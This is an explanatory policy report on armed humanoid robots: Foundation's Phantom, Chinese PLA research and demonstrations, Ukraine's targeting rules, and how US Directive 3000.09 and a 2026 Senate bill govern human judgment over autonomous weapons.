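A supplier can write such a limit into a contract. According to The Independent (Uganda), the AI company Anthropic had a contract that barred the use of its technology to program autonomous weapons to kill without human involvement. The White House rejected the restriction, although it was in line with the government's own protocol, and on 28 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. A start-up that hopes to sell thousands of robots to the same customer has a reason not to ask for a similar clause.

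The promise also fits badly with what Foundation says the robot is for. In a 2025 interview, which Tangermann quotes, Pathak argued that enemies won't expose themselves to a docile robot, and concluded, "So you have to be first body and deadly." A robot that draws out a gunman and then waits for somebody to study the video gives him time to shoot first or take cover again. An army could accept that risk, since it would lose a machine and not a soldier. Being able to hesitate without risking a soldier's life is one of the better arguments for sending a robot, and Pathak's argument gives up that advantage.

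A Phantom could walk, climb and carry without an operator and still need permission to fire, so The Next Web is only partly right to see a further conflict in the company's ambition to "reduce teleoperation needs over time". The number of robots is a bigger worry. Pathak has talked about 100,000 robots, and eventually about swarms of thousands carrying out complex operations. One person could supervise several robots hauling crates, but if three of them meet armed men at once, some will have to wait for approval or fire without it.

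Without a binding clause, the promise depends on officials who can test the robot and reject it. Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the contracts "corruption in plain sight". A company spokesperson told CNBC that Eric Trump had invested before he became an adviser. None of the reports offers evidence that anyone has tested the robot too leniently. But the officials who would have to reject an unsafe Phantom work for Eric Trump's father, so the public has more reason than usual to ask for test results that outsiders can check.

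### Ukraine's rule and Ukraine's practice

Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The article doesn't quote the rules or explain who enforces them. If the prohibition covers ground robots as well as drones, an armed Phantom in Ukraine would need a person's approval before attacking anyone, and neither of Pathak's exceptions would apply.

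Practice is less clear than the rules. The same article cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal describes the test as a one-off and doesn't say whether the prohibition was already in force. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants the rules to change. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step, which the rules currently reserve for them.

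TIME reports that Ukrainian quadcopters with AI can attack soldiers without a human in the loop when communications fail. However, in a March 2025 interview in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar, who used to work in Ukraine's defence ministry, recalls people in the Ukrainian military telling her that they were "so far from real killer robots". Her interview is older than the TIME report, and the technology has advanced since.

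Part of the disagreement may come from loose wording. If a pilot picks out a truck and the drone then loses its signal and finishes the approach by itself, a person has still chosen the target, and the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definitions. If the drone starts looking for a truck only after it loses its signal, no person has chosen the target. Journalists can describe both as attacks without a human in the loop, but only the second clearly breaks a ban on autonomous targeting. A humanoid inside a concrete building would often lose its signal, so a Ukrainian commander who wanted to arm one would have to decide almost immediately whether it could choose its own targets or only attack those a person had chosen.

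### Soldiers' lives and the human shape

LeBlanc told TIME that sending robots to war in place of soldiers is "a moral imperative". He spent 14 years in the Marines and took part in more than 300 combat missions. His nine-year-old son wants to become a Marine too, and LeBlanc told CBN that he has nine years to develop robots "so that there's no job left for him".

The argument is strong for supply runs in Ukraine, where drones make almost any movement near the front deadly. But it applies to robots in general, and a tracked carrier available now saves more soldiers than a humanoid that might be ready in two years. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities also doubts that fewer casualties would always be good for peace. She told TIME that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war."

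LeBlanc responds to fears about the machine's judgment by comparing it with simpler weapons. A landmine kills whoever touches it, friend or enemy, and he told CBN that a weapon with AI can only make better decisions than a pit with spikes in it. That is a very low bar, since most governments have banned anti-personnel mines precisely because they kill soldiers and children alike. A humanoid can also walk up to people, whereas a mine stays where somebody put it.

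Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that lethal autonomous weapons of any shape lower the barrier to war, dehumanise conflict and blur accountability. She finds the human form "extra worrying". As humanoids become common in civilian life, people may see them as familiar and trustworthy, and so misread the danger when an armed one approaches.

The black, faceless Phantom doesn't look very trustworthy at the moment, and TIME's reporter found it dreadful to look at. But Foundation sells it for factory work as well as to the military, so van Rooijen's scenario would require only a few years of ordinary commercial success. By contrast, three Russian soldiers came out of a wrecked building in late January 2026 to surrender to an armed Ukrainian ground robot that TIME compares to a small tank. They evidently recognised it easily as a weapon. One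 incident is weak evidence, and neither van Rooijen nor LeBlanc cites an experiment on how civilians react to an armed humanoid.

The human shape may also mislead soldiers. Robert Griffin, who leads the work on Alex, told the BBC that people "get an impression of human-level capability by seeing the human form", although these systems can't yet cope with open-ended uncertainty. Soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. A commander who would never send a tracked robot alone into a crowded stairwell might trust a Phantom there because it looks as capable as a person.

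According to TIME, one military advantage of the Phantom is that its heat signature resembles a human's, so it may confuse enemy surveillance. An army that values this disguise is unlikely to add bright paint or a flashing light, even though either would help civilians tell an armed humanoid from a person or a factory robot.

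## Humanoid robots in China's military planning

Much of the public evidence about military humanoids in China comes from the prospective buyer, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whereas most public evidence about the Phantom comes from its sellers. Reuters' *From dance floor to war*, the September 2026 review of Chinese records, shows that the PLA is studying humanoids seriously but has publicly sought to buy very few.

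### Tenders, contests and training data

Interest began to grow in 2024, when the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research institution, co-hosted a forum that included a session on military humanoids. By June 2025 the university was describing a robot competition as a step towards the battlefield. In one event, simulating "infiltration behind enemy lines", robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. Another was based on a scenario in which they would check identities, inspect discipline and patrol military bases.

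The purchases Reuters describes are modest. In May 2025 the PLA issued a tender for a single humanoid, with installation and technical training. Four months later, a notice for a robot perception and "dexterous operation" system listed an NUDT contact address. Reuters could not tell whether anyone had filled these tenders. In June 2026 the PLA set aside roughly $300,000 for equipment that gathers and labels training data for humanoids, such as camera images, radar readings, records of movement and details of passable terrain. That is less than the US Army offered in prize money at its humanoid competition. However, the PLA may also buy robots without issuing public notices.

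The data system is the most relevant to supervision, because a robot's training data shapes what its software can recognise. Terrain and motion data would help a humanoid keep its footing. Before anyone could sensibly let it pick out targets, it would also need training examples of armed men, frightened residents and people surrendering. Reuters doesn't mention any of these.

The PLA can buy from a huge domestic industry. Chinese manufacturers accounted for about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Bank of America figures cited by Reuters. The quality of their robots is less certain. USCC's *Humanoid Robots* (2024), a background paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, cites a Chinese analyst's view that the country's robotics firms lagged behind foreign ones in precision, durability and reliability. That view is two years old, but Reuters still describes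 humanoids as energy-intensive and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

Accounts differ on whether China or the United States is ahead. Reuters reports that the American robotics industry trails far behind China's in legged machines. Wu Minwen, writing in the state-run China Youth Daily, considers the US Army ahead because it has chosen Alex for trials and two Phantoms have gone to Ukraine (*人形机器人上战场*, 2026). These accounts could both be right, since Reuters is comparing industries and Wu is comparing armies.

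Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit, though a search of public records can't rule one out, and neither China's defence ministry nor NUDT answered its questions. The finding fits what specialists say. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Reuters that humanoids aren't practical battlefield systems now but could be in five to ten years. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in November 2025 that humanoids still had unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. But he expected them to "stream onto the battlefield" if the technology improved, costs fell and factories could produce them at scale.

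Four-legged robots are further along than humanoids. In November 2026, China.com's *机器狗扛枪射击太帅了* reported that a brigade of the PLA's 78th Group Army had held a live-fire exercise with remote-controlled robot dogs carrying guns. World Journal's *新利器？* (2026) describes state-television footage of a beach-landing drill in which "robot wolves" carried assault rifles and rocket launchers ashore while soldiers controlled them from terminals in the rear. The PLA therefore has some practice in arming legged robots and operating them remotely.

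### Six robots and an occupied building

The most detailed Chinese scenario for humanoids in combat comes from an August 2025 paper by researchers at NUDT's test centre in Xi'an. According to Reuters, they modelled an urban assault force with equipment they thought could be available between about 2030 and 2035. Two assault teams share six "combat robots" and work with ground troops to clear an enemy-occupied building room by room. The robots can be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles.

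According to Reuters, the paper did not specify the robots' weapons, how they would deal with civilians, or their rules of engagement, which are the orders that tell a force when and against whom it may fire. The PLA may still have such rules, since armies often keep them secret and researchers at a test centre would not normally write them. A study of how to divide robots between teams could also omit them for convenience.

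But the omissions affect even a purely military estimate of how well the force would perform. If a person has to approve each shot, robots that find people in different rooms at the same time may have to wait for approval, unless the teams bring more operators. If the robots may fire on anyone they classify as an enemy, the force takes the building faster but at much greater risk to residents. Any estimate of speed or casualties therefore depends on an assumption about who approves fire. This is an inference from the scenario, because Reuters does not report the model's results.

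The type of weapon also affects what an operator needs to know before approving its use. An operator approving a rifle shot has to judge the person in the robot's sights and anyone behind him. Before approving a demolition charge, the operator would also need to know who is in the next room, which the robot may not have seen yet.

The attackers' own soldiers would be in danger too, because they would be moving through the same smoky corridors and pointing rifles at doors. *军用人形机器人走向战场，“终结者”来临？* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site The Paper, warns that a malfunctioning robot that shot at friend and enemy alike would be a disaster for its own side. Even a commander who did not care about the residents would therefore have a good reason to want a person able to stop the robots.

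The five-to-ten-year horizon is a forecast about equipment. It says nothing about when commanders would let the equipment shoot.

### Verify, or warn

According to Reuters, a July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, considered how robots might be authorised to fire on a living target that a human had verified. Deutsche Welle's *解放軍報喊話「機器人變戰鬥員」* (2026) quotes the passage at greater length in Chinese, and the quoted text is more permissive than Reuters' summary.

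The article proposes detailed combat rules that distinguish between targets, places, times and degrees of harm, with firing authority granted "flexibly" as the situation requires. For example, a humanoid that finds a living enemy target might have to wait until a person has verified the target and given permission. Or it might have to give a warning, and fire if the warning has no effect. The robot would also have to tell living targets from other kinds and choose a suitable means and level of force.

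The version with verification looks a lot like human-in-the-loop control. The robot finds a target, a person checks it and gives permission, and the robot fires. How closely it matches depends on how long the permission lasts, which the quoted passage does not specify. If permission expired as soon as the target went out of sight, a person would have to check again, and this would be human-in-the-loop control in the strict sense. If it lasted until the robot had a clear shot, the robot would be a semi-autonomous weapon in American terms, with the same danger of shooting someone who had surrendered since the check.

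What the person verifies also matters. Confirming that the figure on the screen is a live enemy soldier is easier than confirming that it is lawful to shoot him at that moment, because he may be too badly wounded to fight.

The warning version involves much less human control. The quoted wording joins the two options with "or" and mentions human approval only in the first. Read literally, it would let the robot find a person, shout a warning and shoot if he failed to respond. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, that would be an autonomous weapon, or an operator-supervised one if somebody could halt it in time. Human sentries follow a similar rule, but they can notice that someone approaching is deaf, drunk or too badly hurt to raise his arms. The article may assume that a person would also approve a shot after a warning, and its wording is a newspaper example, not a military order.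 Still, anyone who knows the article only from Reuters' summary could conclude that it proposed human approval for every shot.

The authors may also see human approval as temporary. According to Deutsche Welle, they expect humanoids to begin with support work in low-threat areas and eventually replace soldiers in direct combat. PLA Daily published another commentary on humanoids in October 2025, which examined their combat advantages, according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’*. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Trung Quốc phát triển robot hình người trong quân sự*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, describes an article from that month, probably the same one, as predicting that control would move from remote to semi-autonomous to fully autonomous. If the PLA is heading that way, a rule requiring human verification could lapse as the robots improve. Neither report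 says what a robot would have to demonstrate before anyone loosened the rule.

In July 2025 the Chinese commentators Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang warned in PLA Daily that widespread use of military humanoids could cause "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", as reported by Dang in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*. Their article was probably the same one that discussed firing authority. They wrote that such robots plainly break the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and they called for ethical and legal research.

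An anonymous blog post, *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings"* (2025), adds that they wanted designers to build in constraints that would "suspend and limit excessive use of force in a timely manner". The blog is a weak source for the wording, and even if the quotation is accurate, it doesn't specify whether a person or the robot's software would suspend the force. This matters because software that has misidentified a farmer as a gunman is unlikely to detect that its force is excessive.

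Wu shares Jennifer Kavanagh's worry that fewer casualties could make leaders readier to start wars.

### Robots on show

The humanoids China has shown publicly rely on people far more than these forecasts suggest. In November 2025, the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing demonstrated a fighting robot to Chinese and foreign cadets. According to eWeek's *China Unveils 'Real Steel' Combat Robot in High-Tech Military Showcase*, an operator wore a light motion-sensing device and the robot copied each punch and block, with AI helping to translate the movements.

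*Chiny zrobiły swojego Terminatora. Pierwszy taki żołnierz-robot zadaje arcyważne pytanie* (Chip.pl, 2025) describes the Chinese robot as advanced remote control rather than an autonomous soldier. It notes that there were no independent tests in bad weather, in cramped buildings or under fire. It also raises the question of transmission delay, which is a particular problem for a robot that copies a person's movements. If the video takes time to reach the operator and the movement takes time to travel back, the robot will block a blow too late.

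In December 2025 the PLA's Eastern Theater Command released a montage of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming Taiwan's defences. AI generated the footage, so it is evidence only of what the command wanted people to imagine.

Norinco (China North Industries Group), a state-owned arms group, showed a humanoid robot called Fuxi swinging a baton and carrying a shield at the World Robot Conference in August 2026. The Paper reports that Fuxi can carry non-lethal weapons on its arms and calls it the first publicly shown Chinese humanoid that can be armed. Norinco lists sentry duty, reconnaissance and patrols among its uses, and says an operator can control it through a separate teleoperation system. A guard robot with a baton, which could be posted at a barracks gate, is much simpler than the Xi'an scenario, but it would raise the question of who authorises force much sooner.

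In December 2026, state television showed a humanoid robot crawling forward and placing a dummy demolition charge. The robot also knelt and waved to three robot wolves behind it, a gesture that, according to the broadcaster, meant the way ahead was safe. 24 Канал cautions that the scene doesn't show that the robot assessed the situation or decided to move the group. A person could have done both, or scripted the sequence in advance.

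If the robot did make such a judgment, supervising it would be much harder. According to Global Times, it carries a communications node linking it to other unmanned machines through optical fibre, 5G and a "frequency pairing" technique. One of the robot wolves can carry explosives for suicide attacks. A humanoid that failed to detect a family behind a door could therefore send a bomb towards them by reporting that the route was clear, without firing anything itself. Its supervisor would need the authority to stop the wolves as well, or each wolf would need an operator who checked the humanoid's reports. No published account of the demonstration explains which arrangement the designers intend.

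Each communication link has limits. A robot controlled over fibre has to trail a fibre-optic cable around corners and over rubble. 5G needs a base station within range, which an attacking force would probably have to bring. Wu warns that controlling humanoids by radio exposes them to jamming, hacking and electromagnetic-pulse weapons. Global Times doesn't say whether the node also carries the operator's commands or only messages between machines.

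Global Times also relays a state-television report that the humanoid was tested in mock streets built for urban combat. But the footage it describes there shows a reporter following the small robot wolf, and does not show how the humanoid handled doorways or stairs. If the commentator Song Zhongping is right that the humanoid still needs a person to get it around obstacles, it would need help almost constantly in the Xi'an scenario, because a furnished flat is full of them. Six such robots could easily require six operators, plus anyone who approves their fire.

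The reporter who wore the teleoperation device said it could carry human experience to the front while the humanoid "brain" was still immature. She described remote control as a way to cope with the robot's limits, and the robot's makers would have little reason to keep it for that purpose once the software improved. If the PLA wants a person to approve lethal force after that, it will need a rule requiring that approval.

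### Who would give the permission

Deutsche Welle reported that in March 2026 a spokesman for China's defence ministry said people should lead military uses of AI. According to Reuters, the ministry's position is that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control. These two positions are not quite the same, because an officer who sets a robot's mission and leaves the rest to its software is arguably leading it but hardly controlling each shot. Neither report quotes a definition that shows which the ministry meant.

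The PLA's command system makes it harder to tell which human would decide. Its units generally have a commander, responsible for operations and training, and a political officer, responsible for Communist Party work, morale and discipline. The two share responsibility for the unit under the leadership of its Party organisation. The PLA Daily passage that Deutsche Welle quotes requires a person to verify the target but doesn't say whether that person is the operator, the commander or the political officer.

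How dual command would apply to robots can therefore only be inferred. The two officers could plausibly agree in advance on the limits called for in PLA Daily, such as which buildings, hours and kinds of target a robot may engage. The political officer could then object before the operation began. But the officers couldn't confer over each shot while a gunman was aiming at the robot or at the soldiers behind it, so verification would almost certainly fall to one person, probably the operator. Unless the officers recorded their agreement, each could later say that the other had set the limits.

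On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry also announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of civilian humanoids, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The standard would cover how to trace responsibility and require each robot to have a unique code that nobody can alter. Xinhua's report discusses homes, elderly care, childcare and public services and doesn't mention the armed forces, although the PLA's news site republished it. If the PLA adopted the same requirement, investigators could establish which robot had fired, but they would also need a record of each permission to find out who had allowed it to fire.

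## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the bill that would write it into law

The US Department of Defense already has a public written policy on autonomous weapons, whereas the PLA Daily article only proposed rules for when a robot may fire. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 as the first American policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The department reissued it in January 2023. In an official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core was unchanged and that the update reflected new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment.

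The directive is internal policy, so the department that has to follow it can also rewrite it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite. Days later, a Senate committee approved a bill that would turn much of the existing policy into law, which the department could not change by itself.

### Armed and unarmed machines

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through use in combat. It covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so a guard robot that decided by itself whom to hit with a baton would have to comply. It also covers remotely operated armed vehicles that have autonomous functions.

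The Department of Defense excluded cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand from the directive. It also excluded unarmed platforms, even fully autonomous ones, and anything else that isn't a weapon system. Excluding unarmed platforms is sensible for trucks and surveillance drones, which can't shoot until somebody fits a gun. But it also leaves out nearly everything that American forces have publicly tried with humanoids, including Alex's walk at Quantico. A company could spend years teaching a robot to open doors, search rooms and recognise people without the directive applying to any of that work.

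### How much judgment is appropriate

The directive requires every weapon it covers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and the phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase does not mean that a person must approve each shot.

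Other provisions partly explain the phrase. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. People can therefore exercise much of that judgment before the robot moves, by choosing the building, the hours and the kinds of target.

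Suppose a captain checks that a warehouse has no civilians inside, then sends in an armed humanoid for ten minutes. She has used considerable judgment, even if the robot picks its own targets. If she sent it into a block of flats with the same settings, she would be guessing who was behind each door. The directive would let officials call her level of judgment appropriate in the first case and inadequate in the second, but it contains no test that would require them to.

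The standard is loose because it has to cover both missile defence and a robot in somebody's home. A rule that a person must approve every shot would severely weaken a ship's defences against a volley of missiles, which may arrive faster than anyone can approve the interceptions. But the looseness also means that an outsider can't tell in advance how the department would allow a robot to be used in a home.

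The directive also accepts some risk of hitting the wrong people. It requires designers to minimise failures, a term that covers jamming, software errors and operator mistakes as well as broken parts. But it defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. It sets no figure for an acceptable level.

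The interface requirements are more concrete and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither provision sets a time limit or requires an emergency stop.

The directive's reference to "functions" happens to suit a humanoid. An operator might want to disable the trigger finger but keep the balance software running, since a robot that loses all power may fall over while holding a loaded rifle. The directive's wording would allow this design but doesn't require it.

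### Four officials, six signatures

Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate judgment, keeps to limits of time and place, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
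| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise appropriate judgment; safeguards, training and monitoring are in place; engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour; the legal review is complete |

The officials mostly judge a design and plans at the first stage, while at the second they need evidence that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training work. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports the officials. If they refuse approval, the department may not develop or field the weapon.

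Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can take it outside the approval, and it must then go through both reviews again. This should matter a lot for humanoids, because their makers promise that the same robot will do many jobs. Approval to guard an ammunition depot would not obviously cover searching houses, even with the same robot and rifle.

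The reviews also come fairly late. Formal development starts only after the early stage of maturing the technology, and the directive's definition of fielding leaves out tests, exercises and experiments. Judging from these definitions, a contractor could probably give a humanoid a rifle and let its software choose targets on a test range before any of the four officials had approved the project, though other safety rules would still apply. But fielding does include the operational use of prototypes, so a unit would still need the second review before taking a prototype on a real patrol.

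In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The directive's other requirements for human judgment, testing and a legal review would still apply. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce the waiver. DefenseScoop describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive and to which weapons, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews have been.

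### The exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets in local defence, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. They may defend fixed installations with personnel or platforms with people on board, and may do so over a network.
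3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, in accordance with the department's policy on non-lethal weapons.

Materiel means equipment, as opposed to people. A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that defenders can't deal with them one by one. Non-kinetic force, such as jamming, works without physical impact. Only the second and third exemptions let an autonomous weapon use lethal force without senior review, and both require a supervisor and a materiel target.

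A humanoid that shot down drones attacking a manned outpost could therefore be exempt from senior review if an operator supervised it. The same robot would need review if it could also select the soldiers following the drones as targets. Neither the robot's shape nor its type of gun affects whether it needs review.

An enemy's humanoid would presumably count as materiel too. A supervised gun that defended a base against a rush of humanoids might then be exempt, although its software would have to tell robots from people, including surrendering soldiers. That would be difficult if the robots had the Phantom's human-like outline and heat signature. The 2023 text was probably written with missiles and drones in mind, which don't look like people.

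Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review. The acquisition under secretary must also make sure that programmes document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't require programmes to publish this documentation.

### One humanoid in five forms

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Its questions closely follow the exemptions. The same humanoid may or may not need review, depending on what it carries and who chooses its targets.

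| Form | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries supplies, unarmed | No | No |
| Fires a rifle by teleoperation | Yes, at least if software helps with the shooting | No |
| Fires at a target the operator chose | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Chooses human targets under supervision | Yes, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Yes, at both stages |
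| Unarmed but able to pick up a rifle | Unclear | Not while it stays unarmed; after that, it depends on who would choose the targets (inference) |

The supply carrier is the easy case because the flow chart does not apply to it. It may still hurt someone by falling on them or blocking a stairwell under fire, but other safety rules would have to cover those risks.

A teleoperated robot that fires only when its operator pulls a trigger does not require a senior review. It engages only targets the operator has selected, so it fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A robot with no autonomy at all would arguably fall outside the directive, and so would not need the review either. A humanoid is unlikely to be in that category, because software at least has to turn the operator's movements into the robot's and may also steady the rifle.

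A robot that fires at a target chosen by its operator is exempt only if it has no autonomous mode. Its software may already find armed men and present them to the operator, so removing the step where the operator selects one could take only a small change to the code. The directive would treat the result as a new autonomous weapon that needs approval. It also makes senior field commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody modifies or uses a weapon this way without approval, though enforcing this requires someone to notice the change.

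A robot that selects human targets needs both senior reviews, even if a person supervises it and it is used only for defense. For example, a robot sentry at the gate of an American base would need them if it selected people to shoot. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons from killing people, and the reviewers can approve such weapons or refuse them.

### The robot that can pick up a rifle

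The last form is difficult because the directive never defines "unarmed" and takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms. A gun on a truck needs a mount and usually some wiring, which an inspector can see. A humanoid can pick up a rifle in seconds and put it down just as quickly, so an inspector who came the day before or after it used the rifle would find an unarmed platform.

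Intended use may settle whether some robots count as armed, because several of the directive's provisions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon. If a contract covers only carrying boxes, and nobody has trained the robot on firearms, it is reasonable to call it unarmed even though its fingers would fit a trigger. Otherwise, almost any capable robot hand would count as a weapon. The argument is weaker for the Phantom, because Foundation's contracts include weapons handling and its co-founder promotes humanoids as able to use the rifles soldiers already carry.

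One could also read the exclusion literally, so that a robot stays outside the directive until it holds a weapon. A programme could then develop the software for finding, tracking and aiming at people without the first review, and the senior officials would see the robot only when everything except the weapon was finished. That would defeat much of the purpose of early review, but the text doesn't clearly rule out this reading.

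The more sensible reading is that the exclusion ends once the department plans for the robot to use a weapon or permits it to. Whether the robot then needs senior review would depend on who selects the targets, as with any other armed robot. On this reading, a sergeant who handed a rifle to a supply robot with target-finding software might create an unapproved autonomous weapon. This is an inference, and the department has not publicly explained how it would treat such a robot. Its working group can advise whether a weapon needs review, but only when an armed service or another part of the department asks.

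Commercial robots make the timing worse, because if the department buys a finished humanoid built for car factories, most of its development is over before any official could review it. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department develops and then fields, which suggests that a finished purchase might need only the second.

### An order to rewrite the rules

The memorandum that ordered the rewrite, NSPM-11, encourages such purchases. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to DefenseScoop, it gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires an annual review to keep up with AI systems. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego quotes passages from the memorandum about removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI.

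Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent the letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June (Gallego, 2026). He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how changes might increase the risks to American troops. He wrote that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an allied government might respond by restricting American use of its bases or airspace. That would give an adversary a reason to cause an incident by manipulating weapons the Americans had fielded hastily.

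His six questions covered protection against friendly fire, enemy manipulation and harm to civilians in host countries. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body, had its own staff for reducing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June.

Friendly fire is an especially serious worry with humanoids because they are given a human shape so that they can work in the same rooms as soldiers. A missile battery rarely has to recognise friendly infantry coming round a corner. Manipulating the robot could also be fairly easy. An enemy who learned which tools its software mistakes for a rifle might only need to leave one where a farmer would pick it up.

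The short deadline doesn't prove that the new rules would be weaker, since the department could use them to clarify, for example, the status of a robot that can pick up a rifle. Gallego's suspicion rests more on the memorandum's stated aim of removing barriers. That is a reasonable basis for it, because an extra review by senior officials is an obvious candidate for removal.

Yearly reviews could help the directive keep up with robot software, which changes quickly. More than ten years passed between the directive's first version and the 2023 reissue. But a humanoid might take several years to develop, so officials could approve its design under one set of rules and decide on fielding under another. Developers would also have less reason to build in an expensive safeguard if they expected the next version to drop the requirement.

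### No public revision

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As far as the public record shows, the department had not released a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the last public version. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo with target dates for a new command for drones and robots, but none of the milestones she lists is a new directive.

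The Pentagon could revise the directive without telling the public. In April 2026 the military approved new targeting doctrine without disclosing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine, which Bloomberg's reporters saw, says that humans now initiate actions but anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

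A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements may be true of current practice, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, so the department could change that practice without breaking its own policy. The shift expected in the doctrine, from approving actions to monitoring them, would move an armed humanoid from the third row of the table above to the fourth, where senior review begins under the 2023 text.

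### Clearer terms, or new ones

People who want the directive to keep some force have called for better definitions. In July, during the 90 days, Just Security argued that the disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon is a serious gap, but that the department should update its existing definitions rather than replace them.

Humanoids give some support to that view. The basic distinction between a weapon whose operator selects the targets and one that selects its own applies as well to a humanoid as to a missile. Two smaller terms cause the problems. "Intended" allows a weapon capable of full autonomy to count as semi-autonomous because of how its users plan to run it, and "unarmed" is not defined. Adding a sentence that states when a robot with hands becomes a weapon system would settle more about humanoids than a new theory of autonomy would.

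Tighter wording has drawbacks. Engineers tend to design around a precise definition, and one written for the robots of 2026 may be outdated by 2030. If the department defined a humanoid as armed whenever it could physically fire a rifle, it would have to treat a robot that changes aircraft tyres as a weapon. It would be better to base the definition on whether the robot's software or training includes the use of weapons, but somebody would have to inspect the software.

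"Appropriate" is harder to make precise, because its vagueness lets the standard cover so many weapons. The department could keep the word and publish examples, including one for a robot entering an occupied house. Developers would then know roughly what the senior officials expect, and the public could object to examples that seemed too permissive.

### The Senate committee's bill

Limits that AI suppliers place on the department have become harder to rely on. According to the Arms Control Association, the department's policy now requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and its dispute with Anthropic showed what may happen to a company that refuses. If suppliers can't restrict how their products are used, any limits have to come from the department itself or from the law.

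The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. Its provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The provisions keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would put the existing senior review into law. The department could then no longer abolish the review by revising the directive.

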